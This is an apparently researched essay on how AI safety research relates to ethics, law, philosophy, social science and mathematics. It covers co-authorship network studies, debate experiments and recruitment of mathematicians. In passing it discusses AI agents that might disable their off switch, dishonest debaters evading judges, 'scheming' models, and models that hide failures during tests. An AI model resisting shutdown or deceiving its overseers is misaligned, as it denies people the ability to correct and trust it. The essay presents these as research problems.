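The comparison is limited because the removal worker already knows the customs, while the robot would have to learn them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later studied that kind of learning with researchers at DeepMind. In a simulation they published in 2022, agents gathered berries and could punish one another for eating forbidden kinds. One kind was poisonous, but its effects were too delayed for agents to connect them easily with the berry. Groups that also had a pointless ban on a harmless berry became better at enforcing and obeying the important ban, apparently because they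 got more practice. Legal theorists had reason to test a useless rule because real societies have many of them, whereas a computer scientist trying to design good rules would have had little reason to do so.

### The five traps

Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who had helped turn the four-fifths rule into a formula, later wrote a critique of that kind of work with Selbst, danah boyd of Data & Society and the sociologist Janet Vertesi. Their paper, "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019), drew on science and technology studies, a field that examines how people and machines work together in practice.

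Computer scientists learn to treat part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore what surrounds it. This makes large programs manageable. Selbst and his co-authors named five mistakes it can cause when the goal is fairness:

| Trap | The mistake | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Judging software apart from the people who act on it | Testing a risk score but not what judges do with it |
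| Portability | Moving a tool into a setting with different needs | Using a hiring program's idea of fairness in a courtroom |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness | Equalising error rates while defendants have no way to dispute a score |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Judges stop asking about things the score seems to cover |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be software | Predicting who will miss a court date when a text message could remind them |

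The framing trap is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose a program rates 100 Black and 100 white defendants as moderate risks and recommends releasing all 200. Any test of the program would show that it treats the groups identically. But if judges overrule it and jail 30 of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones, a Black defendant is twice as likely to go to jail as a white defendant with the same rating.

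The economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation for a defendant rated as a moderate risk if the defendant was Black.

A researcher who accepts the point has to run a different experiment. Ben Green and Yiling Chen of Harvard gave people risk scores and measured their predictions instead of the program's accuracy. They found that people used the scores differently for Black and white defendants. Green and Chen presented this work at the same 2019 conference as the paper on the five traps, so that paper cannot have inspired their experiment, but it gave names to a change that some computer scientists were already making.

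The traps are less helpful for deciding how much social context to include. A study that considers the judge could also consider the police who made the arrest, the schools and the housing market, but no study can include everything. A computer scientist can fairly ask which omissions would change the result. Dean and colleagues report that critics complain of the "mathiness" of purely formal work on fairness, but they also think the tension between formulas and social context is an essential part of the research.

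### Whose values should a system follow?

Many AI safety researchers hoped to avoid choosing values. Dean and colleagues describe an approach in which a system learns what people want by watching what they do, so its designers never have to say what is right.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) that designers have to choose what an AI system should aim for before it can start to learn. Suppose a man who has been trying to stop gambling asks an AI assistant to find him a betting site. An assistant that follows instructions will find one, and so will an assistant that has learned from his past behaviour. An assistant that follows what he would want if he were calm and well informed might refuse. One that serves his interests might suggest a helpline, and one that follows moral values might also consider his children.

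Gabriel looked for principles that people could accept as fair despite their deep moral disagreements. He did not think that anyone needed to discover the true morality first. Designers might look for ideas that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights. They might combine people's opinions through something like a vote. Or they might use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and ask what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. All three approaches have problems. For example, shared principles may be too vague to decide hard cases, and a majority can outvote a minority on something that matters far more to the minority.

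In 2023, Gabriel and other researchers at DeepMind published an experiment based on the veil of ignorance. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game where some players gathered wood on richer ground than others. The assistant could either maximise the group's total or help whoever was worst off. Participants who did not know which ground they would get were more likely to choose help for the worst off. Asking people to choose a principle was a change of method, because researchers who train models usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. However, people's preferences in a small game are weak evidence of what justice requires.

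Some philosophers now write instructions that companies use directly. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, leads Anthropic's work on the character of its model Claude. She was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. It describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, and the company uses it in training. This means that a handful of employees are answering questions that Gabriel wanted settled by a procedure the public could accept as fair.

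Fellowships have given other philosophers time to work on technical problems. MATS has a track for mathematical and philosophical work on subjects such as agency, trust and AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should consider). In 2023 the Center for AI Safety ran a fellowship for philosophers. One fellow, Elliott Thornley, worked on how to build a useful agent that does not resist being switched off.

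Decision theorists often assume that a rational agent can rank any two outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to disable its off switch if it would rather run for longer, and to press it if it would rather stop early. Thornley, a philosopher, proposed training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. He and several collaborators tested this idea on simple agents that collected coins in tiny grid worlds, using a reward based on his argument. The more often an agent had already chosen a running time, the less reward it got for choosing it again. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random how long to run.

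### Debates without machines

In February 2019, before Askell joined Anthropic, she and Geoffrey Irving published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" while working at OpenAI. Irving had helped to devise a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question too hard for a person to answer alone, and the person decides which one won. The method is useful only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones in front of a human judge, who may be tired, biased or easily charmed. Whether this is true depends on how people make judgments, which computer scientists have no special skill in studying.

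Language models in 2019 were too weak to argue well, so Irving and Askell suggested testing debate with people alone. Two people who knew a subject would argue in place of the AI systems, a layperson would judge, and social scientists would help design the experiments. If liars often beat honest experts, researchers would find out before building anything that relied on debate.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 on experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters avoided being caught by keeping their claims vague or changing what their words meant, so the team let debaters cross-examine each other. It was harder to stop a dishonest debater from giving an argument with so many steps that the honest one, despite knowing it was wrong, could not find the faulty step. In response, Irving and two colleagues published a new version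 of debate in 2025, with a proof that it avoids this problem under certain assumptions.

A 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues gave more encouraging results. People debated questions about a story that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be lying.

By 2024 language models could argue well enough to replace the human debaters, and in some studies a weaker model also replaced the judge. This removed the practical reason for inviting social scientists, although researchers had not settled how well people judge such arguments. Bo and colleagues observe that researchers working on AI supervision usually treat human participants as parts of the test and seldom study them for their own sake. Irving kept looking outside computer science. The Alignment Project, which began while he was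 at the AI Security Institute, invited proposals from cognitive scientists.

### Why so few researchers study people

Bo and colleagues asked AI researchers why they do not do more research with human participants. They interviewed 17 researchers: six from technical research, five who study AI in its social setting, four from governance, and two from moral and other normative research. They also surveyed 93 people. Researchers in every discipline said that such work would be useful more often than they did it.

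The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect), respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average, lack of money 2.3, difficulty finding participants 1.8 and worries about their careers only 0.9. One interviewee gave up a planned $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A third had to recruit participants several times because scammers kept signing up.

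For junior researchers, a supervisor's opinion could matter as much as money. One doctoral student, whose supervisor was interested only in better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

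Researchers also disagree about what such studies are worth. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate methods for investigating four dangers, from biased decisions to human extinction. Researchers who study AI in its social setting rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods when the danger was serious and present. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, at 0.42. It shrank by 0.38 if the danger was minor and by a further 0.33 if it lay in the future. On these estimates, a typical technical researcher would slightly prefer to leave people out of a study of a minor future danger.

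Technical researchers were less sure how to do studies with people, and one suspected that interviews were easier to manipulate than numbers. But several interviewees who valued research with people thought that many existing trials were badly designed. Companies update their models so often that a careful study may describe a product that is no longer in use.

AI research has gone wrong before by leaving out the people who use its tools. Researchers on explainable AI spent years building tools to show users why a model had reached its answer, assuming this would help them decide when to trust it. Experiments later found that explanations could make people rely on the model even when it was wrong.

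The interviews probably overstate the field's interest in research with human participants, because most of the 17 interviewees, and everyone on the team that interviewed them, already had some experience of it.

### Recruiting mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute is an attempt to bring the mathematics profession into AI safety quickly. He announced it in September 2026, two months after winning the Fields Medal. His co-founder is Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview for a German newspaper. Tsimerman had first said he would join OpenAI's safety team. Jackson writes that he founded the institute instead, while Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave from the University of Toronto to work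 at OpenAI.

The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester, starting in January 2027. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten quotes a target of 30 to 100 mathematicians for September 2027. A hundred would increase the technical workforce McAleese counted in 2025 by about a sixth. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the mathematicians will learn existing theories in seminars and working groups, and publish lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would take too long.

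In Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), Tsimerman criticises developers for asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and more or less leaving it there if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer systems that cannot carry out certain operations until some other condition holds, though he admits that this is much easier said than done. His description is a caricature, since safety researchers also examine the insides of models and restrict what the models can access. Still, tests can find faults but cannot prove that none are left.

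People used to trust a cipher until somebody broke it. In the 1980s cryptographers defined security precisely: an eavesdropper who knows that an encrypted message is one of two possible messages should not be able to do much better than guess which one it is. Cryptographers could then prove that a cipher met this definition, as long as some mathematical problem was as hard as they believed. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, hopes to do the same for AI, though nobody yet has an equally good definition of a safe AI system.

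Several other organisations are looking for theorists. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety. The Alignment Research Center, which has eight employees, is looking for a mathematical way to predict what an AI system will do, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times report. One of the eight, Mike Winer, gave up a career in physics to join in 2024. When he presented his work to visiting mathematicians from Berkeley and asked whether it made sense, they looked at him in silence, which suggests that even able mathematicians need to learn the subject.

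A commenter in the forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubts that recruiting brilliant people helps, and thinks that three times the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. This is one person's impression, and Tsimerman's career is some evidence against it, because he used an idea from mathematical logic to make progress in geometry. But geometers could already state the problem they wanted to solve, whereas in AI safety, he told Be Giant, "we don't have the right ideas yet".

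He also told Understanding AI that he expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon at the work they do now. If so, his recruits may not be needed for long to prove theorems about safety, and would be more useful for working out which theorems are worth proving.

### When a collaborator makes a difference

A paper's author list is a poor guide to whether another discipline changed the project. Five computer scientists wrote the paper that turned the four-fifths rule into a formula, though its central idea came from law. An argument by the philosopher John Rawls, who died in 2002, determined the design of an experiment at DeepMind. The labels researchers give themselves are not much better as a guide, since 77 of the 93 people surveyed by Bo and colleagues identified with more than one area.

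The stage at which a collaborator joins seems to matter more. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) describe choosing what a program should predict as interpretative work that comes before the rest of the work. Someone who joins after that choice can comment on it but will rarely reverse it.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. The engineers plan to collect conversations and score the chatbot's replies for signs of encouraging dependence. A psychologist who joins when the scores are ready can suggest a better introduction and a paragraph on limitations. If she joins at the start, she might say that dependence shows in what people stop doing, such as phoning their friends, and that no conversation with the chatbot would reveal it. The team would then have to follow people for months.

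Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for studies that include people to look well founded but aren't designed carefully enough to answer their questions. They worry that conferences could encourage this by requiring human participants before researchers know how to work with them. They recommend instead that doctoral students have supervisors from two disciplines, and that funders allow for the higher cost of studying people.

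The budget may be the best place for a funder to check how much influence a collaborator from another discipline will have. If it covers only a few days of a psychologist's time and includes no money for participants, the team has already limited how much she can change the research.

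## Do safety researchers and ethics researchers work together?

Safety researchers and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, though the best-known figure probably makes them look more separate than they are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) produced that figure by mapping the co-authors of papers at 12 AI conferences. It found that 83.1% of the links between authors join two people from the same community.

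### Where the 83.1% comes from

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at large conferences on machine learning and language processing, at FAccT and AIES, and at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "power-seeking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias" and "informed consent". They then used a language model to screen the papers that matched at least one term, keeping the 6,442 whose main topic was safety or ethics.

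A paper's score is the proportion of its matching terms that come from the safety list. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller classed the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the 609 in between as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. The network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who have written a paper together.

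Some links would stay within a community even if nobody cared which side a co-author came from. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links go to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links go to other ethics researchers. Working back from those percentages, 1,000 links would divide as follows:

| Who the link joins | In the network | If authors mixed at random |
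|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 469 | 306 |
| Two ethics researchers | 362 | 200 |
| One of each | 169 | 494 |

Links between safety and ethics researchers are about a third as common as they would be if authors mixed at random. This comparison is more useful than the share of links that stay within one community, because about 51% would do so by chance alone. Safety researchers account for about 55% of all link ends, so if the ends paired up at random, about 31% of links would join two safety researchers and about 20% would join two ethics researchers.

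Even that comparison probably exaggerates the division, because the study seems to have assigned each author with a mixed record to one side. Roytburg and Miller count 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, yet the three published percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups.

A joint paper affects how its authors are labelled. Suppose an ethicist has two papers, one on fairness and one written with a safety researcher about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules. The second paper may contain enough safety terms for her to be labelled a safety researcher, and their collaboration would then count as work within one community. Labelling each author only from papers written without the co-author in question would avoid this problem.

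The keywords are also imprecise. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, and so do "interpretability" and "explainability", although ethics researchers have studied explanations for years. Roytburg and Miller tried the lists on 225 hand-labelled papers. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also produced many false matches. The language model removed irrelevant papers, agreeing with two human checkers more than 90% of the time, but the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics.

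The choice of conferences also affects the result. FAccT and AIES supply about a fifth of the papers, and AI safety has no equivalent conferences. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community publishes, so its safety researchers are mostly people who write for machine learning conferences. An earlier section showed that few such people now have visible ties to the safety field's own organisations. Researchers who do have such ties may be more separate from ethics researchers than this network shows.

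The study also doesn't compare these two fields with other pairs of fields. Machine translation and computer vision researchers may co-author papers just as rarely, without anyone calling it a schism.

### Do a few people hold the two communities together?

Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between the safety and ethics communities as fragile and dependent on a few central people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. Of these chains, 58.0% pass through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, and 88.1% pass through the top 5%.

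But most of this concentration doesn't depend on who works on safety and who works on ethics. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Any co-author network has a few senior people with many collaborators, and most long chains pass through them. Losing them would also disconnect researchers within each community.

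Distance in the co-author network is better evidence of a gap. Within five co-author links, a safety researcher can reach 23.6% of other safety researchers but only 16.9% of ethics researchers. The latter figure is 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. However, an ethics researcher can reach only 15.0% of other ethics researchers within five links, slightly less than the share of safety researchers they can reach. The ethics community, which draws on many disciplines, seems to be loosely connected itself.

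### Four ways to treat the other side

People can use each other's ideas without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore looked at what papers do with the other community's arguments. They had a language model score the full text of 3,536 papers on how directly each one engages with the other side and how far it combines the concerns of both. The scores sort the papers into four groups:

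| Form of engagement | What it means | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not take up the other side's ideas | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Places the two sets of concerns next to each other without examining the disagreements | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Examines the disagreements and looks for shared work | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other side | 1.5% | 0.3% |

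Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper on making image recognition work with blurry photographs has no particular reason to discuss racial discrimination, yet it would be classed as disengaged too.

The other three groups contain 163 papers. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's whole approach. Some give serious arguments, for instance that fears of losing control assume AI systems work much better than many of those in use. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety (40% versus 25%), but usually only in passing.

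Papers meant to join the two subjects are mostly about values. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 deals with making systems robust against attack, a subject of 20% of disengaged papers. Philosophers and engineers can evidently discuss whose values a system should follow, but they have hardly begun to work together on the engineering.

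These groupings are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is not a fully independent check.

### The argument over distraction

Critics have long argued that AI safety diverts money, talent and attention from people AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. If preventing a future catastrophe always comes first, someone kept in jail because of a biased program may wait indefinitely for help.

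Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Gender Shades", and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost anything a person can, back through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue on engineering grounds that researchers should build tools with defined purposes, such as programs that read X-rays, because developers can test these but can't test a system that is supposed to do everything.

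The engineering argument is stronger than the historical one. The history may help explain who was drawn to the idea of AGI, but it cannot show whether a very capable system would resist being switched off. Safety researchers can also accept that nobody knows how to test such a system and still argue that someone has to study the danger because companies are building it anyway. MIRI even agrees that nobody should build one now.

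Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, objected more to the methods of AI safety than to the concerns behind it. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science*, they argued that its mainly technical agenda could not answer the most important questions. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They also noted that large companies claimed to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

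Those cuts are evidence about the companies' priorities, but they do not show that safety research was the cause, since a company trying to save money might have cut the teams anyway. Research on ethics has grown alongside concern about catastrophe. Submissions to FAccT rose by 21% in 2026, and ten foundations have promised $500 million for giving people more say over AI. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety research, but there is no way to observe this.

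Safety researchers, in turn, usually complain that ethics research is hard to use. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. An engineer who reads that a model should be more just may not know what to change in its training. The criticism is fair for some papers, but it fits the field as a whole poorly, because ethics researchers have produced so many formulas for fairness that some of them have complained about it.

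Many safety researchers reject the description of their work as "long-term". Those who expect AGI within a few years believe a catastrophe would harm people now alive, and they consider it more urgent than most present harms. Much of the argument over priorities is therefore about how soon very capable systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

### Distrust

Some of the hostility is personal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe critics who attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, and safety advocates who dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers". Separate funders and conferences make these caricatures easier to maintain, because people on each side seldom have to repeat them in person to the other.

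Broadening "AI safety" to include present harms can look to ethics researchers like an attempt to absorb their field. In November 2023, as Britain held a summit on AI safety, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people who worried about present harms applauded. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, had reservations because the speech still tied policy to the goal of "safe AI". Chen is policy director of Data & Society, one of the ethics community's main institutes.

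Ethics researchers also had grounds to describe their work as safety. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" a year before the summit, and its first principle was that systems should be safe and effective. The blueprint's idea of safety included independent audits and protection from discrimination.

### What holds the safety community together

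Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the safety community from outside in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they examined four areas of the community's activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

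These activities support one another. For example, a computer science student might join a campus reading group and find a forum where people debate how AI will change the world. Forecasts there convince her that there may be little time left, and a careers adviser suggests working on AI safety. From papers posted on the forum, she learns which technical problems the community considers important. She then earns money working on one of them through a prize competition judged by people whose posts she has been reading. When she takes a job at an AI company or a policy institute, she brings the community's assumptions with her.

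Ahmed and her colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge the claims it produces, because those claims now influence governments. According to the notes for the Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from American fear of China.

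A community's sense of urgency can be justified even if the community itself produced it. But the study gives a reason to discount agreement among its members. If ten people on one forum each put the chance of disaster at 20% after reading one another's posts, their forecasts are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

The study focuses on the safety community and examines the ethics community in less depth. Economists and physicists also have reading lists, prizes and favourite problems, and the FAccT community seems to share political views, judging by the small survey described earlier. The study is therefore good evidence of how the safety community recruits and persuades people, but weaker evidence that this community is unusually closed.

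### Publishing quickly, with little outside review

Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason more clearly and avoid common biases. The posts are free to read, and detailed comments can arrive within hours. Conferences are much slower, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compared three months in this field to three years elsewhere.

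Comments on a forum, however, come mostly from people who already use it. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits new members once existing members trust them, usually because of what they have posted on LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to be admitted. David Krueger, who has tried to persuade safety researchers to publish more widely, found that a common reason for not doing so was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

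That saves time, but it excludes the people most likely to notice a shared assumption. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare recent studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with ape-language experiments from about fifty years ago. The scientists who taught chimpanzees to sign were eager to find language and read too much into what they saw. Researchers who already worry about rogue AI could make the same mistake, particularly if their friends review the work. The group made this comparison because it takes the risk seriously and wants better evidence.

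*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a formal code of conduct for research. It starts from a difference between safety research and most other AI research. A team can prove that its model translates Finnish by showing it doing so, but to claim that the model will never help build a weapon, the team has to rule out failures under conditions nobody has tried, possibly including failures that the model hides during tests. Average scores are of little use for that, because a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may do something terrible in the remaining 0.1%.

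The code has eight principles, including independent verification. It sets four levels of disclosure so that a team with dangerous or commercially secret results can still let someone check them. The code is meant to produce a research record that outsiders can inspect and challenge, but it would not certify any system as safe.

To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers:

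| What the paper contains | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A substantive discussion of remaining risks or limitations | 9 |
| Results for the worst case or under attack | 4 |
| Adequate openness about methods and materials | 1 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |
| A reference to an independent check of its main claim | 0 |

Navaie treats the last row as the most important. But a paper announcing a new result can hardly refer to a replication, because nobody has had time to do one. It would be fairer to follow the same ten papers for two years and count how many of their results someone else had checked. The sample is also tiny, and only the proposal's author coded it. Navaie is preparing a larger study with a second coder.

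Another difficulty with the proposal, which Navaie acknowledges, is that a laboratory that adopts the code alone will publish more slowly than its rivals and reveal more of its weaknesses. Funders could solve this by requiring and paying for outside checks of important results. Some of the checkers could come from the ethics community, which has tested companies' products without permission since Sweeney's study of advertisements.

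### The case for joining up

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran two neighbouring research centres in Cambridge, argued that it was a mistake to divide concern about AI into near-term and long-term camps, and that researchers should pay more attention to the connections between them. For example, a government that employs people to inspect hiring software will already have experienced inspectors when it needs to examine something more dangerous.

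In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked for connections between safety and ethics research by reviewing 383 safety papers, nearly all peer-reviewed. They found that most dealt with practical faults in existing systems, and the largest group was about coping with noisy or unusual data. They concluded that presenting AI safety as a campaign against human extinction drives away people who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes anyone who doubts the predictions of extinction suspicious of safety measures in general.

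The review shows how much other work deserves to be called safety research. It is a less reliable guide to the safety community, because its database search used terms such as "robust" and it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Undesirable behaviour, a category that includes systems resisting correction, was the rarest subject among the papers, though it is one of the main worries of many people on those forums.

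In their later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for connecting the two fields' research problems before trying to unite their communities. One possible starting point is how safeguards interfere with each other. Researchers have found that some methods for stopping a language model from producing abuse also make it treat marginalised groups worse. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of abusive messages but also 2% of harmless ones. A safety team might be satisfied with that, but an ethics researcher would check whose harmless messages it blocks, and might find that the rate is 1% for standard English and 12% for a dialect spoken mainly by a minority. Both tests are easy to run if a team thinks of them.

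Another shared problem arises when many organisations use the same model. If ten employers buy the same hiring software, all ten may reject an applicant it misjudges. Similarly, a weakness in one widely used model could make thousands of AI agents fail together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that connected the two communities' work on such collective failures.

Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attacks and treats groups fairly. They also want conferences to hold joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to coauthor papers. The benchmark seems the better idea, as long as it reports the two results separately so that a high score on one cannot hide a low score on the other. Requiring joint authorship would probably produce some real collaborations, but also some papers that list a sociologist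 who did none of the work.

### Meeting in the same place

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the main organisation set up to bring safety and ethics researchers together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and another in 2026. According to Bo and colleagues, it attracts a substantial number of technical safety researchers, unlike FAccT and AIES.

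Safety and ethics researchers can attend the same conference without working together. Roytburg and Miller noticed that IASEAI's call for papers still put safety and ethics into separate tracks, so a safety researcher could spend the whole conference among other safety researchers. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than other researchers did. IASEAI could measure its effect by checking whether people from different tracks later write papers together, though two conferences are too few to judge by.

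The two groups have worked together more closely on joint reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which summarises the evidence on AI risks for governments, had reviewers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation as well as from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its contributors included Stuart Russell, Nelson and Deborah Raji, who worked on the follow-up to "Gender Shades". Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness. That seems harsh, since it has a section on bias, but much more of it is about other risks.

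*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on the Columbia Convening, a meeting about safety and openness in AI. Its 20 authors include Raji and people from the AI Now Institute, Partnership on AI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The report doesn't prove that its contributors regularly do research together, but they had to agree on its text.

A few projects try to combine the two groups' methods. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the groups and proposes topics that need both technical and social research. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, participants at a workshop Lazar helped organise noted that safety research mostly leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a good deal about how AI affects people. The participants did not settle what part those groups should play.

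### The case for staying separate

Some supporters of AI safety fear that broadening the field would create unnecessary political opposition. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who thinks that people committed to diversity programmes benefit from confusing their cause with the prevention of human extinction. A politician who shares his opinion might support tests for bioweapons risks but reject the same tests in a bill that also covers bias.

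*AI Safety for Everyone* raises the opposite concern, that talk of extinction puts off people who would otherwise support safety measures. Neither prediction about how an audience will react comes with much evidence. Which one is right probably depends on the country and on which party is in power. An advocate who needs votes from both sides may do better with two separate bills.

Working separately can also protect criticism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour joint work, acknowledge that open confrontation can expose who gets to decide what counts as serious research and whose evidence people ignore. A critic who shares a grant with the people she criticises may soften her objections. Gebru and Torres would probably not have written their paper as part of a joint project with effective altruists.

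Safety researchers and ethics researchers want incompatible things on some questions, such as whether companies should release open-weight models. Once a company releases such a model, it cannot stop users from removing the safeguards, so many safety researchers want limits on the release of the most capable ones. Many ethics researchers worry more that a few companies will control the technology and decide who can afford it, and open models reduce that danger. A joint committee could write a statement that both sides would sign, but it might have to be too vague to help a government decide whether to permit a particular release. The government would learn more by hearing the two arguments separately, each from people who believe it.
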